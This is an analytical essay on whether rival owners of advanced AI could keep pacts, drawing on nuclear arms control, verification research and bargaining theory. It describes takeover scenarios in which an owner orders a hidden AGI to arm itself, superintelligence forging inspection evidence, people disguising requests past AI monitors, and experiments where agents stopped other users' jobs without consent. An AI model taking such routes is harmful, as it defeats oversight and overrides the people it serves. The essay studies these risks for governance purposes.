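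AI systems may be more alike than governments are, especially if they are copies of one model or respond to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose which service to use. In some groups all nine agents saw the same random number, and in others each agent saw a different one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both kinds of group, but the groups with a common number left more capacity unused. Similarity therefore hurts agents that need to spread out. If the agents instead needed to keep a pact, similarity could make their nine decisions closer to a single decision, with the risk that all nine defect for the same reason.

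The right-hand column matters more for AI. If a pact among fifty parties could survive five breaches instead of one, it would last the year with probability 0.96. An agreement to cut pollution can survive a few breaches, but an agreement not to attack cannot if the first attacker wins everything.

### Herd's argument

The alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks superintelligence would put us in that second situation. His 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that developers succeed in making AI do what they want, and argues that disaster is still likely. The argument runs as follows:

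1. The first AGIs will obey particular people. Herd thinks obedience is easier to build than good values, and that the people in charge of AI projects like power.
2. If progress is fairly gradual, the first owners will find it hard to stop everyone else. They would have to sabotage other projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or start a nuclear war. They may not have the nerve to try.
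3. More and more people will therefore own AGIs that can improve themselves.
4. Any owner can order an AGI to hide, build automated factories, and improve its intelligence and weapons until it can take over. The factories could be underground or far from Earth.
5. Whoever does this first probably wins, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Peaceful owners lose to vicious ones.

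Herd thinks people could survive with a few such systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". The risk rises with the number of owners. If each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of ordering a successful takeover, the risk with five owners is about 0.5% per year, or 39% over a century. With a thousand owners, it is 63% in the first year.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth and fifth steps, which fail if the other owners would notice the factories in time, or if defenders could survive a first strike and retaliate. Herd cites a more careful version by Eli Tyre, which says that a preemptive move against other projects is needed if some way of fighting favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and also takes few resources to prepare or is hard to detect in preparation. Tyre thinks this is quite likely because an attacker can choose among all the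 possible ways of fighting, so defenders who have secured the power grid and the nuclear arsenal could still lose to an attack they had not considered.

Herd's first step is also less secure than it looks, because developers could build systems that obey most orders but refuse to help anyone take over the world. A thousand owners of such systems would be less dangerous than five owners of completely obedient ones. But this works only if owners can't train the refusal out and nobody builds a system without it.

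### How quickly new owners could appear

The third step is partly a claim about prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

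Prices fall fastest for new abilities, at about 75-fold per year initially and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

If a dangerous level of capability costs $1 billion a year to run when it first appears, and the price falls 13-fold per year, the same capability would cost about $6 million after two years and less than $500,000 after three. Even at the slower rate of 4.7-fold, it would cost about $45 million after two years and $10 million after three. Many small companies and some individuals could then afford a technology that was once affordable only to large states and companies.

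These prices cover only running a model, which somebody must first train. Newcomers can avoid the expense of training if a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough hardware can then run it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The lag is six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. If developers kept publishing weights up to the level of superintelligence, new owners would appear within a year of the first. But developers may well stop publishing before then, and governments may force them to.

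Keeping up with the leaders is getting more expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listings put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer can obtain last year's capability at low cost while falling further behind the leaders in total computing power.

Whether such a newcomer counts as a party depends on Tyre's distinction. If the more intelligent side wins conflicts, the leaders can mostly ignore an owner who is a year behind, and the number of parties stays small however many people own advanced AI. If attackers win even against more intelligent opponents, that owner is as dangerous as anyone else, and cheap access is a serious problem.

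### Keeping newcomers out

One reply to Herd is that a few owners will continue to hold most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China has much less computing power. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

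This gives governments a short list of companies to watch. But these companies rent much of their hardware to others, so there are more users than owners. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a new project would have plenty of hardware to use if it could get access. Hardware also leaks across borders. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that from April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

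The first owners might also block newcomers deliberately. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd came to think they probably would, even at considerable risk. He hopes for a global moratorium on new projects, in which the existing AGIs enforce the ban and their owners share the benefits widely. A few owners with a great deal to lose are the kind of group Olson would expect to provide enforcement.

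The owners of superintelligent systems would have to agree on whom to exclude, and rivals often want their own allies to be strong. The Soviet Union helped China work towards an atomic bomb in the 1950s, then withdrew its help. Each owner might likewise support a moratorium in general but make an exception for an ally.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of whether a few powers can keep a decisive technology from spreading. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970, and to fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

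Kennedy was describing what would happen if efforts to control the weapons failed, so the low number doesn't show that his fear was unfounded. The main effort was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and now has about 190 members. It has been in force since 1970, although the simple formula would give a pact of that size less than a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting a year if each member had a 0.95 chance of complying.

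Part of the explanation is that most members never wanted a bomb. The treaty has also survived breaches by Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which all ran secret weapons programmes while they were members. Several other things helped limit the number of nuclear states, but only some of them apply to AI.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects these plants, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one weapon. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, since few companies can make them. But chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied. A thief who steals a model's weights gets the result of an enormous training run and needs only the hardware to run it.

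The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between five recognised nuclear states, all of which tested a weapon before 1967, and its other members. The others give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five still have their weapons, and many other members resent this. An AI bargain could offer more, because superintelligence would presumably be useful for almost everything. Its owners could sell access to medicines, designs and advice without handing over the system. But the customers would depend on the owners for as long as the arrangement lasted, and no leading power has yet made such an offer large enough to persuade a serious rival to stop developing its own system.

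West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built nuclear weapons, but they had American promises of protection. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end weapons programmes in the 1970s. Ukraine received weaker assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia when it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. AI has no comparable system of guarantees. If superintelligence could defeat an ally within hours, a promise to defend that ally would work only if the defences were already in place.

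By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and they shared an interest in avoiding a world with twenty nuclear states. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), think the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only then. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. On AI, the United States and China are closer to the situation of 1946 than to that of 1968, because the leader still hopes to stay ahead.

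India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states could tolerate this because a few North Korean bombs can't disarm the United States or China. Herd argues that one successful holdout with superintelligence is enough to end everything. The treaty's record is therefore good evidence that dangerous technology doesn't always spread quickly, but it does little to show that a pact could survive the arrival of a few determined newcomers with superintelligence. Nuclear newcomers also usually needed years to build a first weapon, which left time for threats and bribes, whereas open-weight AI models currently take months to catch up.

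Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that the comparison is useful despite large differences between the technologies. It provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and arms races, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Most work on an "IAEA for AI" stresses the limits of that model. Some authors instead adapt particular parts of nuclear governance. For example, "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues, would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with rules for its use and shared benefits. Critics say such schemes, like the original treaty, divide the world into a privileged club and everyone else.

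### When a million copies are one party

The number of AI systems running at once will far exceed the number of nuclear states. Stewart reports an estimate by Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million frontier agents simultaneously. If every agent were a separate party, agreement would be hopeless. Even if each of a million independent agents had only a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, the chance that all of them would keep a pact would be just 37%.

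Copies may not be separate parties in any useful sense, though. They can have the same weights and instructions, and an owner can update them all together. A government with a hundred million loyal copies might act more like a single person than any human government has. It would also have no officials who might leak a plan or refuse to carry it out. On this view, the parties are the owners of controlled systems, or groups of independent systems with the same aims, and there may be only a few of either.

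Two experiments from late 2026 tested whether copies of current models act together. In the first, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

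Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, built programs to detect sepsis. Those built by teams of the model caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than those it built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So more capable models are not reliably better or worse at working in teams.

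The cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each expect someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between one agent and nine in the sepsis task, but the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best results came from appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and giving every agent a written safety specification.

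In that experiment, all nine agents had the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to a world where AI systems have rival owners. They built 77 scenarios in which users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and compared teams of these agents to one coordinator that served every user.

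When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Teams that could not communicate achieved only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Larger teams were also more passive, with 66% of Sonnet 5 agents taking any action in teams of four and only 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop.

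On average, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, so an outcome that looks efficient for the group can involve some parties overriding others.

Many of these failures had simple remedies. In group bookings made by personal assistants, an agent often completed the order before reading another agent's message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate at the clinic from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A superintelligent system would presumably read its messages and find good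 procedures for itself, so the size of today's gaps is weak evidence of how such systems would perform.

The experiments are more informative about what separate agents need. Copies of the same model failed to act as one party when they had different users, and sometimes even when they had the same goals. An owner can fix this within a group of copies by appointing a leader. In the shared computing budget experiment, a team lead told to put the most valuable work first outperformed the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen. In a multipolar world, no one has the authority to appoint a leader over all the rival owners, so they would have to agree on one first.

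## Whether each side can check what the others do

Rival owners who can't agree on a leader may still cooperate if each can see that the others are keeping their promises. A state can check some of this alone, with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It needs the other side's help to check the rest, usually through inspections, sensors or records.

Imperfect verification can be enough. In the assurance game described earlier, A holds back only if it is more than 75% sure that B will too. Suppose A is 60% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheating B 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 83%, which is above the threshold. It is therefore puzzling that rivals so rarely allow inspections.

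### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the lack of arms agreements to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn where the base keeps its fuel and how to destroy it. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but that doesn't explain why a state that wanted to prove its innocence wouldn't let inspectors go anywhere.

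In their model, state B might arm in secret while state A watches. In each period, secret arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. *G* is what B gains from having the new weapons, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it. *S* is the largest reward A can offer for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future gains, A can keep B honest when

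[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain. A withdraws the reward if it discovers either the attempt or the finished weapon. With λ = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, A has to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If *G* doubles to 100, or λ doubles to 0.2, that rises to almost nine in ten.

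This condition sets a minimum level of openness. A second condition sets a maximum, because if B reveals too much, A would do better to attack than to keep the deal. Suppose any inspections able to catch more than 60% of attempts would tempt A to attack. An agreement is then possible with the first set of numbers but not with the other two.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always make a deal, however quickly B could arm and however much it would gain. A would see any cheating immediately, so it would be no worse off than without a deal. Superintelligence would probably make secret arming faster and more rewarding, but in this model those changes prevent an agreement only if inspections also reveal secrets or can't be made good enough.

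Iraq shows how the trade-off can contribute to war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people trying to overthrow him, so he had good reason to fear that inspections would put him in danger. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The trade-off may not fully explain Saddam's resistance, though. Coe and Vaynman also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him another reason to resist permanent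 inspections.

A state may resist inspection to hide its weakness as well as its strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks were low. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers ended up limiting large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards.

With AI, the leak could be worse than in any of these cases, because an inspector with full access to a model's weights could copy them.

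### When peaceful and military uses look the same

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and concluded that two properties matter most to how hard a technology is to inspect. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would learn.

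| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: treaties with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: treaties that relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: almost no treaties |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that armies and businesses both rely on. Space technology is an example, since both depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. They failed each time, partly because only inspections could establish what a spacecraft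 was for, and those inspections would have revealed too much sensitive information.

A technology can move between these categories. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they limited missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move to underground silos from the same kind of launch pad that space rockets used. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

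Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military AI would look like civilian AI from the outside, and showing a rival the algorithms could reveal secrets about everything that uses them. They suggest that states limit how they use AI instead of what AI they have, although others would then discover a violation only after it had done damage.

This forecast applies best to agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone, but an agreement could restrict both. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors wouldn't have had to tell civilian lorries from military ones. That would have done enormous economic damage. A ban on all large-scale AI training would likewise spare inspectors from having to tell civilian AI from military AI, but it would do a similar kind of damage, and inspectors enforcing it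 would still see commercial and military secrets.

### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a dead-zone technology but provided for no inspections. Its members promised not to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins for hostile purposes. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation with tens of thousands of employees.

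In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Inspections might not have exposed it much sooner, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still miss cheats.

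The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did much better. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991. Missiles are large, so inspectors can count them and watch them being destroyed.

But the missiles were just as easy to count in the first round of talks, which ran from 1980 to 1983 and failed. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors roaming American factories either. In the second round, the United States proposed to watch a single missile plant on each side, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026)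 describes the radiation detectors that inspectors used to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy was protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength.

The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and each side then relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019, ending the treaty. American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. The inspections had worked for the missiles they covered, but inspectors might not have found a new one at an undeclared site. American intelligence did detect the missile, but Washington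 couldn't make Russia admit to it or give it up.

Inspectors can count AI chips, much as they counted missiles. Algorithms are harder to check because, as with germs, a few people can develop them in an ordinary building.

### How states could check a halt today

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, have drafted a treaty that relies mostly on the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Each could run its own checks, so neither would have to rely on the other or on a common agency. The coalition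 would attract other countries by offering security and access to AI, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

The main rule limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers can use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| **More than 10²⁴** | Prohibited |
| **10²² to 10²⁴** | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| **Less than 10²²** | No restriction |

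DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the prohibition would start below the amount of computation already used for existing models. Any fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the limit whenever developers reach a given score on broad tests with fewer operations than before.

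To enforce the rule, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under the proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

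At the monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices inside the chips might later do some of the checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which builds on the MIRI plan, also lists cameras, devices outside the chips and cryptographic proofs of what happened in a training run. But either side might suspect the other of tampering with the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is an attempt to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust.

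Governments could start with smaller tests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends trying checks on exported chips first, because the United States already restricts where they can go. For example, an official could ask a buyer at short notice to send back a particular chip. A buyer who had smuggled it to someone else would no longer have it.

The 16-chip limit provides protection at first. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a hidden group of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold every year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could reach the same capability in less than a month.

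The treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, which makes the ban easier to monitor than it might seem.

Research is still much harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A hidden team could do such work without exceeding the 16-chip limit. Scher lists 28 ways to verify research restrictions and expects whistleblowers and spies to be best at finding secret projects. In the Soviet case, about 15 years passed before a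 defector revealed how large the programme was.

The plan has several weaknesses that its designers acknowledge:

- A single discovery can undo years of monitoring. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven.
- A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.
- A member state might run a secret project, or a country outside the treaty might build superintelligence first.
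- Because the treaty lets existing chips remain in use, a state that openly broke it could move quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them.
- If somebody has already trained a model that can do AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but said the political will didn't exist. AI has since taken over more of the work of building its successors, which makes the last weakness on the list more serious. Governments have so far done much less than the plan requires. Even the planned US–China incident hotline would only carry reports, with no way to check them.

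Some people think that AI is an unusually bad candidate for arms control. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, first posted in December 2025, compares it with older weapons on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic value** | Limited | High | Extreme |
| **Military and economic motives** | Mainly military | Mainly military | Both |
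| **Separating civilian from military use** | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| **Verification** | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Observable materials | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly visible |
| **Damage to reputation** | High | Mixed | Low |
| **Substitutes** | Yes | Partial | None |
| **Barriers to entry** | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
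| **Time to agree** | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

AI looks worse on most rows, but Dasdan makes clear that the ratings are one author's judgement. The first three rows largely repeat the point that AI is useful for nearly everything, so counting them as three separate points against it would be a mistake. The last row compares how long past treaties took with a guess at how long an AI treaty would have. Dasdan also treats biological weapons as a case of substantial, if imperfect, coordination, which is generous given the Soviet programme. No row covers the danger that an AI system poses to its own builders.

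### What changes once superintelligent systems exist

A halt requires states to check whether anyone is building superintelligence. If several states already had it, they would also need to know what each system could do and what it was trying to do. A missile covered by the INF Treaty couldn't turn into a different weapon overnight, but a superintelligent system could design vaccines one day and pathogens the next. An inspector who came on the first day would see only the vaccines. Even if rival systems could read each other's code, an owner could give its system new orders afterward.

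Hidden abilities are already a problem. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish a reliable upper limit on what a model can do, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with nuclear inspections, where any trained expert could repeat the physical measurements. Research into what happens inside neural networks hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. This is true of today's models, but the claim that the problem will persist is only a prediction, since better methods, perhaps found by AI, might solve it.

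Hardware may also become a less reliable measure of what each side's AI can do. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms is an estimate from past models, and superintelligent researchers might speed it up. Nobody knows how few chips a superintelligent system would eventually need. But a state that hid a small system could still run far fewer copies than a rival with millions of chips, so counting hardware could still limit how much each side can do. That limit would offer little protection if one small system could carry out a decisive attack.

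Forgery is a more speculative threat. Inspectors rely on logs, video, sensor readings and interviews, and a superintelligent system might be able to fake all of these consistently or break into the sensors. No one has shown this in anything like a treaty inspection. The closest evidence is that people can already disguise forbidden requests so that the software monitoring an AI model lets them through. In the example at the start of this section, suppose forgery cut the inspectors' chance of catching B from 70% to 35%. A clean report would then leave A only about 70% sure that B was complying, and A would race.

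Forgery can also make true accusations less convincing. When Russia denied the American claims about its cruise missile, there was no public recording it had to explain away. If anyone could fabricate a perfect recording, a guilty state could dismiss a real one as fake. Power use, heat and the chips themselves are harder to fake than recordings, especially if each side brings its own instruments.

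AI could also make verification easier. Better spy satellites may have helped make the missile treaties of the 1970s possible, and superintelligent analysts might find hidden data centres by combining satellite images with trade and electricity records. If a state could learn enough without entering its rival's territory, the trade-off between transparency and security would matter much less. The same abilities would also help the rival hide, and it isn't clear whether they would help more with detection or with hiding.

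AI inspectors could weaken the trade-off more directly. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party with full access that reports only whether a state is complying. Human inspectors are poorly suited to this because they remember what they see and may secretly work for a government. An AI inspector could examine everything inside a sealed building and answer yes or no, and the host could then erase it. Scher similarly proposes that an AI system review all of an AI lab's code and report only what bears on compliance.

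AI inspectors could also read much more than people can and work around the clock. Scher points out that constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than that of researchers. Companies already use AI to look for bugs in code and to catch people misusing their models. This shows that AI can do routine checks on a large scale, but not that it can catch a government that has spent years learning how to deceive it.

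The two sides would also need to trust the inspector. China would suspect an American inspector of having secret instructions, and the United States would suspect a Chinese one. If they built it together, each would have to check the other's contribution. A weak inspector might miss what a superintelligent system was hiding, but one capable enough to find it would also be superintelligent, and somebody would have to verify its aims. The INF sensor avoided this problem because it was simple and checked for only one thing. Simple devices could count chips or measure power use, but they couldn't be used to determine what a system intended.

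Even an inspector that leaked no secrets might meet resistance, because it would need access to the system it was inspecting and could use that access for sabotage. A government that depended on its AI system for defence might refuse to take that risk, just as Saddam Hussein refused to open the office that protected him to inspectors.

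## Why agreements fail when power is shifting

Even with perfect inspections, each side would learn only what the other is doing now. Two governments that know everything about each other's forces and aims can still fail to make a deal because both know that one will be stronger next year. Political scientists explain some wars this way, and the same problem could arise between the owners of superintelligent systems.

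War destroys things that both sides want, so James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that there should be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach it. The first is that they hide their strength or bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it underestimated the Japanese army, and Japan couldn't correct the mistake without revealing how it planned to win. The second is the commitment problem, which better information doesn't solve. Both governments may see a good settlement but have no believable way to promise to keep it.

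### Settling a war with a die

Suppose A would beat B with probability 0.9, war would cost each side $1 trillion, and the territory they both want is worth $20 trillion. If they fight, A can expect 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion, and B can expect 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and agree that B keeps the territory if it lands on ten and A takes it otherwise. This would give them the same odds as war and save each side $1 trillion.

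But A still has its army after losing the roll. It can accept the result and get nothing, or attack and expect $17 trillion. If nobody can enforce the result, A attacks. B's chance of losing everything is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, up from 0.90 if they had fought without rolling. B's expected payoff falls from $1 trillion to about $0.1 trillion, so it would rather fight than roll.

Robert Powell (2006) used this kind of reasoning to revise part of Fearon's theory. Fearon had allowed that two sides might find no peaceful settlement if they wanted something they couldn't divide. Powell replied that they could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, so the obstacle is that they can't make the loser accept the result.

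If A and B can divide the territory, they don't need the die. Suppose they agree that A gets $18 trillion worth of it and B keeps $2 trillion worth. Both do better than they would by fighting, and A has no reason to attack for the rest, because a war would bring it only $17 trillion. The deal is self-enforcing as long as A's chance of winning stays at 0.9.

### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose A and B are evenly matched, but A will be much stronger next year. They could agree to share everything equally forever. Next year, though, A could threaten a war that it would probably win, and B would have to accept less. A can promise not to do this, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. B may therefore prefer to fight while it still has an even chance.

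In Fearon's model, B may attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack later, because a stronger A could impose a poor settlement on B without fighting. This can happen even if A is neither greedy nor dishonest and B understands A's motives perfectly.

Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. Let *d* be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and Δ the increase in A's chance of winning. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, B prefers to fight now when

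Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what B gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is the cost of fighting.

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning that makes B fight |
|---|---|
| **10%** | More than 11 percentage points |
| **20%** | More than 25 points |
| **33%** | More than 50 points |
| **50% or more** | No rise is large enough |

A sufficiently destructive war therefore deters both sides, even if one of them is about to become much stronger.

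Agreements are also more likely to fail when power shifts quickly. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the prize, and each side values next year's benefits 5% less than this year's. If A's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 90% within a year, B can expect 45% of the total value by fighting now. By waiting, it can expect at most 23%, even if A gives it everything in the meantime. If the same rise takes ten years, in equal steps, B can get about 51% by waiting, because A has time to compensate B and B loses little by delaying an attack in any one year.

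Some concessions also shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns feared he would use the islands to demand more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Similarly, if the United States gave China advanced chips in return for slower AI development, China would be in a stronger position in the next negotiation. According to Powell, small concessions cause less trouble than large ones because neither side's power changes much at each step. Monthly deliveries that stop if China cheats would be safer than one large shipment, unless one of them gave China enough chips for a decisive project.

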